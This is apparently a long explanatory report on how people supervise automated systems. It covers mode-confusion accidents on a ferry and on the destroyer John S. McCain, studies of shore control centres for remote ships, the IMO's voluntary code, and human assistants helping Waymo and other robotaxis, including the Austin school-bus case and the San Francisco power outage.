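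A small red light in the corner of a button on the panel showed which mode the ferry was in. Each side of the panel had 11 working buttons, identical in shape and colour, and three of the lights on each side were lit in normal running. An alarm sounded whenever Backup mode came on, but once the captain had reset the alarm, nothing reminded him that the mode was still active.

Pushing two red emergency buttons at the centre station would have stopped both engines, whatever mode they were in. The NTSB noted that the mate, who was on the bridge, could have done this if the company's procedures had given him a part in the docking. This kind of emergency stop is valuable because the crew can use it without first working out what is wrong.

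The manufacturer's staff had trained the captain on the new controls, he had trained the company's other captains, and he had been the ferry's main operator for more than six months. But he had rarely used Backup mode with passengers aboard, so he had little practice recognising how the ferry behaved in it.

### The *John S. McCain*, 2017

In 2016 the US Navy installed touch screens in place of the traditional steering controls on USS *John S. McCain*, a destroyer with a crew of 280. The screens were part of a system the Navy had bought largely to reduce the number of people on watch. A destroyer's bridge could hold a dozen sailors or more, and the new system would let as few as three navigate the ship. Miller, Rose and colleagues, reporting for ProPublica, interviewed people involved and obtained a confidential Navy report on what followed.

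The system had problems from the start. In August 2017 alone it issued 63 alerts, mostly about steering. Most were false or quickly fixed, often by restarting the system. The ship had no specially trained technician because the Navy had waived the requirement. Like the engineers who faced too many alarms below deck, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, came to distrust the system. In difficult waters he preferred backup manual mode, which removed some automatic functions and gave him more direct control.

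Backup manual mode on the *McCain* also changed who could take over the steering. In the computer-assisted modes, the sailor handing over control and the sailor receiving it both had to press a button before the steering transferred. In backup manual mode, control was continually available to every other steering station, and anyone at one of them, even at the next console, could take it alone with a single touch. The mode was designed this way so that if an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere could steer without waiting for a reply from people who might be dead. On the cruiser *Chester* in 1913, by contrast, someone had to go to the main panel to move the steering to another station.

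Before dawn on 21 August, the ship was approaching Singapore in one of the world's busiest straits. At about 04:35 the system gave another false alarm, and Sanchez ordered backup manual mode. About 45 minutes later a sailor named Dakota Bordeaux, who had steered the ship alone only six times, took the wheel so that the regular helmsman could eat. Sanchez saw that Bordeaux was struggling to manage both steering and speed, so he ordered Bordeaux to keep the steering and had another sailor, Dontrius Mitchell, control the engines at the neighbouring console, the lee helm.

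The order was sensible, but the crew had hardly practised it. During the handover somebody sent the steering to Mitchell's console as well. Bordeaux turned the wheel a little each way to check that he had control, and nothing happened. At 05:20:39 he called out a loss of steering.

The helmsman was right that his wheel did nothing, but the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concluded that steering control was available at all times. The man at the next console had control and didn't know it. Each console displayed the name of the station in control, in a small box of green text slightly larger than ordinary print. After a month of steering alerts, a real failure must have seemed quite likely, and the report of "loss of steering" led people to look for a fault in the machinery.

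The ship turned because of a second mistake, which left the throttles for the destroyer's two propeller shafts unlinked. Until then, a change to one had changed the other. The petty officer in charge of the two sailors was transferring control of the shafts to Mitchell one at a time through an on-screen menu. He had transferred the port shaft when Bordeaux called out, and then he had to announce the emergency over the intercom. By the time one of the sailors transferred the starboard shaft, the link was gone. Mitchell remembered ticking a box to restore it, but the ship's data show that the shafts still ran separately.

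An officer ordered the ship slowed to 10 knots. Mitchell moved his control, but only the port shaft slowed. The starboard shaft was still set to around 20 knots, so it turned the ship more than 45 degrees to the left in 79 seconds.

As the USS John S McCain turned hard to port, Sanchez looked at the rudder indicator, which read zero. The reading was accurate, and the rudder wasn't causing the turn. The ship was turning because its two propeller shafts were running at different speeds, and nobody checked those speeds in time. According to the Naval Safety Command's *TDINSH USS John S McCain Collision 21Aug17*, 14 people were on watch on the bridge.

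Sailors at an emergency station near the stern also tried to steer, and briefly put the rudder well over to port, which made matters worse. According to the Navy's report, quoted in Paradies (2017), the crew regained firm control of the steering from there and matched the two shafts about three minutes after the first call. The *McCain* crossed in front of the tanker *Alnic MC*, and they collided 3 minutes and 19 seconds after Bordeaux spoke. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

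The bridge team could still have avoided the collision for most of those three minutes. Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports the NTSB's finding that a team that properly understood the situation could have cleared the tanker's bow until about 30 seconds before the collision. That left about 2 minutes and 50 seconds to find out which console had the steering or notice that the shafts didn't match. The warship's crew also failed to warn nearby ships by radio, as the emergency procedure required. Singapore's investigators partly blamed the tanker's crew for doing too little, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* (2018).

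### Training, rest and real throttles

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. Miller and colleagues give details that support this finding. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching sailors to use the system had received less than an hour of instruction himself. The petty officer who moved the port shaft had come from a cruiser without the system and had no formal training on it. The manual aboard was three years out of date.

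The use of backup manual mode contributed to the accident. The NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system stay in the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. It also asked the Navy to write procedures for shifting control between stations, to explain in its manuals how to link and unlink the throttles, and to require sailors to show that they could do both.

Another recommendation was to apply the civilian rules on seafarers' rest to everyone aboard naval ships. Concern about fatigue had already influenced the captain's planning. His navigator and second in command had advised him to bring extra people on watch for the approach, but Sanchez refused because he wanted the crew to have another hour's sleep before the strait itself. Two months earlier another destroyer, the *Fitzgerald*, had been in a fatal collision, and he had heard that some of its sailors had worked 100 hours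 a week. His attempt to reduce fatigue left an inexperienced helmsman at the wheel in heavy traffic.

The Navy later decided to fit physical throttles and simpler touch screens to new destroyers and to 32 existing ones, over about seven years. A sailor can easily see a mismatch between two levers side by side, and can feel it in the dark. Physical throttles are a good remedy for what happened to the shafts, but a lever's position is informative only to someone who knows what the lever controls at that moment. They would not have shown Bordeaux which console had the steering. The *Seastreak*'s captain had physical levers and pulled them the right way, but the ferry still sped up.

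A Navy spokesman, Commander Clay Doss, maintained that the system had not played a major role and blamed complacency and disregard for the rules of the watch. The NTSB thought that the touch-screen design had made the sailors' errors more likely. Both accepted that somebody pressed the wrong control and that nothing broke. But if the design played little part, better discipline should be enough to prevent such errors, and the Navy would have had less reason to replace the controls.

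### Being aboard

Being aboard helped the crews notice that something was wrong. The *Bright Field*'s pilot felt the engine stop, the ferry's captain could see that he was approaching the pier too fast, and everyone on the destroyer's bridge could tell that the ship was turning. But they couldn't see or feel the state of the control system, which would have explained the trouble. In Endsley's terms, they had perceived the trouble but hadn't comprehended it. The *Royal Majesty* drifted too slowly for anyone to feel. Its lookouts saw the lights of Nantucket, but the officer who heard their reports trusted the map instead.

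In three of the cases the equipment displayed the information, as two abbreviations in the chart room, a red light among other red lights, and a line of green text. On the *Bright Field*, the chief engineer had the information. By Billings's reasoning, the fault lay in how the equipment presented its information or in the crews' training. More sensors would have made little difference. Even short distances within the ship mattered somewhat, because the *Royal Majesty*'s receiver was out of sight of the main console and the *Bright Field*'s bridge spoke to the engineers by telephone.

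Only the *Royal Majesty*'s officers were out of the loop in the way Bainbridge described, having watched an autopilot steer for a day and a half. The *McCain*'s crew were steering by hand because their captain trusted the automation too little. Bainbridge's remedy for supervisors who lose their skill is hand steering, but on the *McCain* the switch to a more manual mode removed the protection that would have prevented the first mistake. Whether manual control is safer depends partly on what else changes when the crew selects it.

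A ship with a qualified officer on the bridge can still lack the separate lookout that people often assume comes with a crew. On 10 March 2025 the container ship *Solong* ran into the tanker *Stena Immaculate*, which was at anchor off the Humber estuary in England, and one of the *Solong*'s crew was lost. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch said in an interim report the following month that the *Solong*'s master had been alone on watch and that neither ship had a dedicated lookout on the bridge. Visibility was patchy. The interim report left the causes for later, so it doesn't establish that a lookout would have prevented the collision.

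### What accident reports can't show

Investigators choose their cases by outcome. Nobody writes reports about the thousands of times a crew moves steering from one console to another without trouble, so nobody knows how often the move goes wrong. Suppose a navy makes 20,000 such transfers a year and one leads to a collision. The report could read the same whether crews lost track of who had control in one transfer or in 200, but one would mean the collision was extraordinarily bad luck, while 200 would mean the navy has a serious problem with its consoles.

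The Naval Safety Command has described four mistaken diagnoses on ships that avoided a collision. In one, a ship left the pier with its steering still assigned to the emergency station at the stern after the previous day's checks. The helmsman's wheel did nothing, as on the *McCain*, and he reported a loss of steering. The sailor at the stern then worked the switches and unknowingly returned control to the bridge. The crew took nearly 20 minutes to sort out the problem, but tugs were close by and held the ship in place.

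On another ship, a mariner at the stern mistook his ringing phone for the steering alarm and took control without telling the bridge, while another vessel was steaming alongside to exchange supplies. The crew corrected this within a minute of the bridge noticing. A third crew mistook a faulty compass for a steering failure, partly because the ship had had steering trouble before. In the fourth case, a new helmsman thought the autopilot was on when the ship was in hand steering, and the ship went about 40 degrees off course, towards a tug and its tow.

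Whether these crews came to harm depended largely on what was near them at the time, so counting only collisions badly understates how often people misread their controls. But four anecdotes can't establish the rate either, especially since people recorded them because they were frightening. Official records can also miss a problem that crews have learned to live with. According to Miller and colleagues, the Navy's database of problems with major ship systems had no report mentioning the *McCain*'s system for years after its introduction, although crews had been restarting it and working around its faults.

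The reconstructions have gaps. Neither the *Bright Field* nor the *Seastreak Wall Street* carried a voyage data recorder, which would have recorded bridge conversations and control settings. The ferry's captain didn't mention Backup mode in his account of the voyage until his second interview. The NTSB inferred that he had stayed in it from later sea trials and from engine data recorded once a minute, which showed more torque than Combinator mode would produce at the same engine speed. These data are strong evidence of the mode but only indirect evidence of what he believed. On the *McCain*, investigators used the logs to rule out a malfunction, but all three sailors at the consoles denied touching anything that would transfer steering control, and the Navy never established who did it.

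Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the decisive clue easy to pick out. On the *Royal Majesty*, red lights to port were evidence of a 17-mile error, but they may have seemed routine to an officer who had heard lookouts report harmless lights on most nights of his career. He still had a duty to check, but a report that lists only the clues that mattered makes his failure look stranger than it was. One agency wrote all four of the main reports, so displays and training may recur as criticisms partly because its investigators were used to looking for problems there.

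The NTSB listed the *McCain* bridge team's "loss of situation awareness" among the contributing causes. By itself, this adds almost nothing to the fact that the ship collided with a tanker, and it is the kind of circular explanation Billings warned about. The more useful, specific findings are that nobody on the bridge knew the lee helm had the steering and that nobody noticed in time that the two shafts were running at different speeds. The sailors' testimony and the ship's logs support both findings independently of the collision, and a designer can address both.

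## From 2012: operators ashore supervising ships at sea

Unlike the crews in those accidents, an operator ashore can't look out of the ship's windows or feel the deck move. In 2012 a European Union project called MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks) began work on a cargo ship that would cross oceans with nobody aboard while an operator in an office supervised it. Researchers have since built several shore control rooms and tested seafarers in them. The main experiments tested one design or compared two, but didn't have a second group do the same job aboard a ship. They can therefore show what gives shore operators trouble, but not how much worse off those operators are than officers on a bridge.

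### What a ship handler loses ashore

A handler with good ship sense can often correct for a force before an instrument shows its effect. Man and colleagues describe this as striving for "harmony" between the ship and its surroundings. For example, an officer entering a harbour in a crosswind may feel the hull lean in a gust and add a few degrees of rudder before the ship's track on the chart shifts.

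According to *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), Yoshida and colleagues found in 2020 that seafarers gathered most of their information by sight, followed by balance, the sense of temperature, hearing and smell. This order is fairly encouraging for remote control, because images are easier to send ashore than smells or the motion of the deck.

Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, interviewed and observed 44 maritime professionals on Nordic ferries, in remote operation centres and at related sites. Navigators said they judged angles by eye and picked up cues from informal contact with nearby vessels. Engineers said they noticed odd sounds and smells, such as burning insulation, before any reading reached its alarm limit. In 1970, Commander Chapman had worried about losing these cues, but the engineer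 in his control room could still walk down to the shaft and listen, while an engineer ashore has to ask someone aboard, if the ship has anyone aboard.

Interviews show which cues people believe they use, but not how much worse they would do without them. Some of the seafarers also disliked the idea of working at screens, which may have led them to overrate what they would lose. But Man and Persson work for ABB, a company that makes ship control systems, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

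In an earlier study, Porathe and colleagues interviewed six bridge officers in 2014 to list what an operator ashore would need to know. The list had 165 pieces of information, from the voyage plan to the state of the cargo, so an operator with six ships would have 990 to track. Arholm (2019) pointed out in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* that nobody had tested whether operators needed them all, and that showing them all might overwhelm people.

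### The MUNIN control centre

MUNIN's designers dealt with this by hiding most of the information until something went wrong. Each of an operator's six ships had a panel with nine groups of readings. A green flag on a group meant all was well, yellow meant something needed attention, and red meant the operator had to act. The ships sailed themselves and raised a flag only when their controller couldn't correct a problem. An operator who needed help asked a supervisor, who could call in a captain or an engineer. For delicate manoeuvres, the captain and operator moved to another room, where they could steer with a joystick on a projected chart.

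In the simulator trials mentioned in the first section, Man and colleagues put their five participants through five scenarios over two days. The scenarios were two engine faults, heavy weather, a ship that failed to give way, and a passage through a channel to meet the crew who would take the ship into port. Participants had about two hours to learn the system beforehand, and the mariners took turns as operator and captain.

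One operator missed an alarm because he was busy with several other tasks. Another participant said that without a sound "we probably would miss it". People who did notice an alarm often couldn't tell how serious it was. One said that things had happened fast but that he "didn't have the sense of the urgency". They asked for cameras and engine sound so that they could check what the screen showed.

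Part of the trouble was that a flag shows that a limit has been crossed but not how quickly the situation is worsening. An officer on watch has usually seen the situation develop. Suppose another ship is closing at 20 knots and the alarm sounds at two miles, which leaves six minutes. An officer who has been watching that ship can use nearly all six minutes to respond. A shore team that needs three minutes to work out what is going on has only three left, and would need the alarm at three miles to have six. Man and colleagues concluded that alarm limits taken from a ship's bridge may be wrong for an office ashore, and that alarms there should show a trend.

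In the collision scenario, the operator admitted that he had called the captain late because he thought he could manage alone. He had no rule for when to call. This part of the delay was unrelated to distance, since a junior officer on a bridge can make the same mistake, although a captain aboard may feel the ship turn and come up to look.

The trials had no comparison group on a ship. They are useful for identifying what can go wrong, but they don't support the figure of six ships per operator, which was part of the design. MUNIN suggested that an operator actively check each ship for five minutes and then watch all of them for 30 minutes, but Arholm found no explanation of how the project chose the number of ships or the routine.

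### Watching one, three or six ships

Arholm, then a student at Leiden University, tested the effect of the number of ships at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. Thirteen men with some experience of navigation or vessel traffic work watched one, three or six simulated ships. Each did four 30-minute sessions. Nothing went wrong in the first, which gave them time to build trust in the automation. The other three contained a ship breaking the collision rules, a vessel appearing suddenly on the chart, and a rudder failure. Arholm left out audible alarms and pop-up messages so that participants would not rely on them.

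| Ships watched | People | Self-rated awareness (lower is better) | Self-rated workload (lower is lighter) | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

Participants supervising more ships felt less aware and busier, and most of the change came between one ship and three. But the two ratings were almost perfectly correlated (0.94), so participants may have been reporting the same feeling in both. Arholm concluded that the interface failed to support awareness of more than one ship. This reasonably describes how participants felt, but the other measures don't clearly support it.

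Reaction times did not differ significantly between the groups, and the group with three ships was the fastest. The people with six ships took about 15 seconds longer on average than the people with one, but Arholm had usable times from only four people in each group, and the times varied widely. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to a minute, so the result doesn't show that extra ships are harmless.

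Arholm also measured how close the ships came to other vessels and again found no significant difference between the groups. In one of the incidents, participants who reacted faster kept further away. Those who felt more aware thought they had performed better, but they did not keep significantly further away. With 13 participants, this is weak evidence, but it agrees with the earlier finding that self-ratings often reflect confidence.

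### Newer studies

*Advancing maritime technology* reports one of the few experiments on engineers. Sixteen marine engineers watched a simulated engine room on two versions of a shore display. One version showed only the most important readings, with the rest a click away, and the other showed all of them at once. Each run lasted nine and a half minutes and contained two faults.

Engineers noticed a worn cooling-water pump and a blocked turbocharger filter significantly faster with the fuller display, and more of them detected those faults. For a leaking air cooler and a leaking exhaust valve, the differences were not significant. In one of the two pairs of runs, engineers also understood the state of the machinery better with the fuller display, but in the other pair they misremembered readings more often with it.

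The result is a reason not to hide information to keep a screen tidy, as MUNIN's flags did. An engineer has to suspect a fault before he clicks to look for it. But the researchers ran many statistical tests on data from 16 people, so a few differences may be due to chance. They also compared two shore displays over a video call, so the study can't show how either one compares with standing in the engine room.

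*Role of Onshore Operation Centre and Operator in Remote Controlled Autonomous Vessels* (2024) is a simulator case study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and UiT The Arctic University of Norway. It concluded that limited awareness may keep operators from making the best decisions in complicated waters. The abstract doesn't give the number of participants or mention a comparison with officers aboard, so the study adds little to MUNIN's findings.

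Man and Persson's field study had the most participants and the most realistic setting, since it included working control centres. One centre had up to 13 screens at each workstation, with systems that worked in different ways. On one hybrid ferry, engineers estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mostly because of faulty battery sensors. If operators ashore receive the same alarms from several ferries, they will have several times as many to dismiss. However, Man and Persson didn't measure anyone's awareness, and many of the problems they report are ones participants expected but had not experienced.

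### Delays, mix-ups and cold takeovers

An operator ashore sees the ship as it was a moment ago. Remote pilotage specialists told Man and Persson that delays beyond about one second may be unacceptable in time-critical manoeuvres. Although a ship at eight knots moves only four metres in a second, the delay causes difficulty when the operator is making continual corrections. If pictures take a second to arrive and orders take a second to go back, he waits at least two seconds to see any effect, and may add more rudder in the meantime. Minorsky had shown that late signals can make steering unstable in the same way. The delay hardly matters when the operator is only approving a change of course in mid-ocean.

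Links can also fail completely, as Man and Persson saw during a visit to one centre. The operator then loses the cameras, the radar picture and the means of giving orders all at once, whereas a helmsman whose wheel stops working can still see where the ship is going.

A person watching several ships can also carry an assumption from one to another, which researchers call the carryover effect. Suppose an operator hears over the radio that a fishing boat will keep clear of one of his ships. Ten minutes later he turns to a second ship with a different fishing boat ahead and assumes that boat will keep clear too. Experts and experienced mariners in the ferry study consistently named this as a risk, but the study does not report how often it happens. The effect resembles mode confusion, except that the operator has correct information and applies it to the wrong ship.

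Taking over after a long quiet spell is harder still. Ferry crossings of 10 to 30 minutes on a fixed route give an operator little to do, and participants expected operators' attention to wander and their skills to fade, as laboratory research on being out of the loop would suggest. The design researcher Thomas Porathe, who had worked on MUNIN, argued in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (2023) that an officer following events from a bridge might respond within seconds, while someone who had been busy with a different ship would more likely need minutes. He had no measurements to support this. Arholm's sessions lasted half an hour and the engineers' runs less than ten minutes, so neither experiment tested takeovers after hours of inactivity.

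Adding staff doesn't remove the problem. At one centre, when an emergency on one ship occupies an operator, a backup operator takes over monitoring the rest of the fleet. This lets the first operator concentrate on the emergency, but the backup has to get to know several ships at once.

### A drone pilot's six seconds

Drone pilots have faced these problems for longer than ship operators. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Lynch, Banks and colleagues examined a drone accident on 13 June 2018 to see what designers of ship control centres could learn from it. The drone was a Watchkeeper, a British military surveillance aircraft, and its crew were in a ground station at West Wales Airport.

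The first pilot decided to land early because of gusting crosswinds. An automatic system flew the landing. The aircraft touched the runway, but the system failed to sense the contact, so it aborted the landing, as designed, to climb away and try again. By then the aircraft had drifted sideways over the grass.

The crew thought the aircraft had landed. Air traffic control had told them it had touched down, and drifting off the centreline was common at that airport. The camera was facing backwards, because crews turned it round before landing to protect the lens, and the video now showed grass that seemed to be standing still. From earlier trials, the crew also believed they had to cut the engine quickly if the aircraft ran onto grass.

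Four seconds after the system aborted the landing, the first pilot ordered an abort manually. The aircraft was already aborting, so nothing seemed to happen. Two seconds later he cut the engine at 40 feet, and the aircraft glided across a road into a tree.

The ground station's main flight display had an alert for the automatic abort, and its altitude and climb readings showed that the aircraft was climbing. Lynch and colleagues argue that the alert was too easy to miss and that the video held the crew's attention. In Billings's terms, the crew could have attained the right picture but didn't. A pilot aboard would probably have felt the climb, which would have contradicted the picture of the grass. The crew on the ground lacked that cue and had instead a convincing but partial view from a camera meant for surveillance.

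Other things went wrong that could also happen in a ship control centre. Simulators covered about 71 emergencies, while the aircraft had 760 possible failures and alerts, and no simulator could reproduce this combination. Five people were in a small station where the pilots were used to three. A spare pilot behind them said "engine cut", and the pilots couldn't tell who had spoken. It was also unclear whether the first pilot should have checked with the instructor before acting.

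Lynch and colleagues worked from the official investigation and discussions with four experts, and they acknowledge the effect of hindsight. They note that ships move more slowly than aircraft but are so heavy that operators must make decisions earlier. A ship operator would usually have more than six seconds to check a false belief, but the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had 34 hours and still didn't find their mistake.

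### Giving operators back what they lost

Operators ashore lose the sight, sound and motion of the ship, and the most direct remedy is to transmit these to them. Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) built a workstation over seven rounds of design, with a 225-degree view, sound that seems to come from the right direction, and controls that give physical feedback. They tested it with a small autonomous ferry, the *milliAmpere1*. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* reports that these features "substantially improved" awareness and reduced mental effort, but gives no figures. Because the workstation combined several changes, it is hard to know which of them helped.

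Lynch and colleagues cite other tests with similar results. In an experiment by Lager and colleagues, people detected collisions better with three-dimensional and virtual-reality displays. Osga and McWilliams found that extra pictures and sounds helped operators avoid collisions and respond to alarms, but that a view from a rear camera could distract them, a problem the Watchkeeper crew also had. These gains are relative to other remote displays, so they don't show that an operator ashore can match an officer aboard. None of these designs reproduces the smell of burning insulation, so a ship would need a good detector for it.

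Porathe proposed a "quickly-getting-into-the-loop display" for an operator who has to take over without having monitored the ship. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, the display opens automatically when the ship needs help. It shows only what the operator needs for that problem: the software's assessment of the situation, its planned action, and the time left before it acts. The operator can click on a different plan, but if he does nothing, the ship carries out its own.

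In principle, this would have suited the Watchkeeper crew. The landing system had correctly aborted the landing, and a large message that the aircraft was climbing and needed no action might have stopped the pilot from cutting the engine. The idea is weaker when the automation is wrong. If the software hasn't detected a problem, no display opens, and if it has misdiagnosed one, the operator wastes time on the wrong information. Porathe acknowledged both weaknesses. He had developed the idea at his desk during the pandemic and had not tested it on users.

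The countdown also deals with the missing sense of urgency. A ship in MUNIN could already show a yellow alarm before a red one, but an operator couldn't tell from the colour whether he had one minute or twenty. In Porathe's later sketch, an orange border means that the ship can handle the matter itself, and a shrinking pie chart shows the time left to object. Combined with earlier alarm limits, this should give a shore team some of the warning that an officer gets from watching events unfold, though nobody has yet measured how much.

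Porathe's solution for a broken link was to run a copy of the ship's control software in the control centre. While the link works, both copies receive the same information, so they should make the same decisions. If the link fails, the copy ashore keeps running and shows the operator what the ship is probably doing. Porathe expected this simulation to go out of date quickly and meant it only for short gaps.

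The copy is a more elaborate form of dead reckoning. It can't account for a gust, or for a fishing boat that only the ship's radar has detected. The *Royal Majesty* went aground after its receiver quietly replaced real positions with estimated ones, and a convincing simulation could mislead an operator in the same way. The display would have to make it obvious that the picture was now an estimate and show how old the last real information was.

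To avoid overloading operators, Porathe suggested varying the number of ships each one supervises with the difficulty of the water. An operator might have six ships on the open ocean, fewer in busy areas and only one when mooring. Centres would mix these duties over a shift, and the ships' software would have each operator's expected response time. This is more sensible than a fixed limit, because one ship in a crowded strait can take all of a person's attention. But the figures are guesses. One ferry company told Man and Persson that it envisaged two navigators and an engineer for four to six vessels, which is much more cautious than MUNIN's six ships for one operator.

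The last remedy is for when nobody ashore can respond in time. MUNIN's designers wanted a ship to stop if it lost contact. Porathe objected that stopping may be wrong. In mid-ocean, with no other vessel within 30 miles, the ship might as well carry on until the link returns. In a crowded lane of the English Channel, it should first leave the lane and then stop or anchor, broadcasting a warning by radio. He gave the *Viking Sky* as an example of a protective action taken without regard to the surroundings. Its generators shut down automatically to prevent damage when their oil ran low, which left the ship drifting towards rocks in a storm.

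A safe state therefore has to be safe in the ship's current location. The remedy relies on the ship's software to judge the situation when no person can check it, so it protects the ship but does not improve the operator's understanding of it.

### Remote ships and their rules in late 2026

Full remote operation is still rare, as IMO noted when it adopted its code. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) names the container ship *Zhi Fei* as the first to complete a fully autonomous cargo voyage from end to end, though such a voyage can still have a crew aboard.

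People remain aboard the Nordic ferries that Man and Persson studied. One company planned to let captains keep their authority at first while the control centre ashore gradually took on more, but the rules for passing control between them had mostly not been written. Some navigators wanted people aboard to keep control of manoeuvring for now, while some engineers ashore wanted the centre to be in charge from the start. The head of one remote operation would have had a financial reason to move quickly, since crews make up an estimated 50 to 60% of running costs on short routes. But rules that require a crew remove most of that saving, and an owner who pays for both a crew and a control centre may find it hard to justify the centre.

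IMO's new code would make the centre part of the ship's safety approval. A centre would need a separate certificate for each ship it operates, issued after an inspection that includes tests of remote operation. The certificate would come with a record of any restrictions on the centre and of how well the link must perform. Each ship would also need a document setting the minimum staff ashore. A centre with several ships would need a plan for dividing watches and other tasks, and every national authority that issued one of the staffing documents would have to approve the plan.

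The staffing rules set no maximum number of ships per operator, but an authority may need to review its approval of a centre before the centre adds a ship, for example by going from one to two. This avoids basing a legal limit on experiments as small as Arholm's, but it leaves each authority to decide with little evidence.

Several other provisions address problems that have already caused accidents or trouble in trials:

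- Only one master may be responsible for a ship at a time, even if several share a voyage.
- A screen that shows alarms from several ships must be able to sort them by ship and pass one ship's alarms to another workstation. This should make it harder to mix ships up.
- Operators must be able to override the automatic navigation immediately, through simple controls that don't depend on it.
- A ship that can no longer operate within its approved limits must enter a fallback state, meaning a safe condition chosen in advance, and tell its operators. Designers may have to provide more than one.
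- The rules on a common working language extend to the centre. On the *Bright Field*, the pilot couldn't follow what the crew said about the engine.

Remote operators need at least the qualifications that international rules require of seafarers, plus training in remote work. But a national authority may count time in a control centre as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. This is practical for people with careers ashore, but an operator could keep the certificate for years while their ship sense fades.

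The code's provisions are recommendations for now, worded with "should" throughout. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO has also asked governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships where they can. It does not cover passenger ferries, although much of the Nordic research concerns ferries.

IMO planned to restart its working group in December 2026 to set up a period for countries to gain experience with the voluntary code. It intends to develop the binding version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Only the drafting is scheduled for 2028, although The Maritime Executive reported that the code could become mandatory as early as that year.

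The trial period matters because authorities will have to judge risks that researchers have seldom analysed. In *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025) found that few studies of hazards on automated ships explicitly considered the control centre. An earlier review they cite found only two studies that dealt with communication between ship and shore. Neurohr and colleagues proposed a shared database of technical and human hazards, so that the safety analysis for each new centre would not have to start from scratch.

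## 2023 to 2026: people supervising robotaxis and AI agents

Few ships sail under remote supervision so far, but thousands of driverless taxis already depend on people in offices. The American company Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). The people who help these cars rely on a screen and a data link, as operators in a shore control centre do. People who oversee AI agents also work from a screen, but they supervise software that does office work, often writing other software.

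### How a remote assistant helps a car

In February and March 2026, seven companies, including the driverless truck operator Aurora (2026), answered US Senator Edward Markey's questions about their remote staff. Their letters are the most detailed public account of what these staff do, though each company had an interest in making its vehicles sound independent.

Waymo explained in its letter that its assistants don't watch the cars. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, which a dispatch system passes to an available assistant with the right certificate. The assistant answers a question or suggests a path, usually within seconds, and is then free to take another request. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. Waymo told Markey that its cars settle the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone replies. Some requests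 are as simple as checking whether the last passenger left the car clean.

At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the assistant's screen shows what the car's software detects and what it intends to do next. The companies differ in how far an assistant may go:

| Company | Ordinary help | Moving the vehicle remotely |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answers questions, suggests paths | A tool can edge a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph; by February 2026 staff had used it only in training |
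| Tesla | Gives advice, changes the car's path | Direct control up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | Assesses the scene, suggests paths | None |
| Aurora | Gives information and advice | None |

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Comparing this with the six ships that MUNIN gave each operator is misleading, because no assistant has to keep 43 cars in mind or stay alert through hours in which nothing happens. The drawback is that the assistant starts each request knowing nothing about the last few minutes of the drive. The arrangement works if one look at the scene is enough to answer the question.

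The NTSB found that a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly replied "No", and the car then illegally drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt seems fair. A car can use its sensors to reject a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, but it is much harder for it to check the answer to a question that its software could not settle with confidence. Markey's office also wondered whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw an outdated picture. Neither seems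 likely, since Waymo's staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines, and pictures typically take about 150 milliseconds to reach its American centres. The assistant may have looked too briefly, as Waymo measures its assistants partly on how quickly they handle requests.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote assistants step in. Without that number, people outside the companies can't judge how rare wrong answers like the one in Austin are.

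### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The cars idled in the road until someone answered, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

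SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts some cars more than once. City officials cited company data on nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*), and 1,500 different cars would be about half of Waymo's national fleet.

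People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

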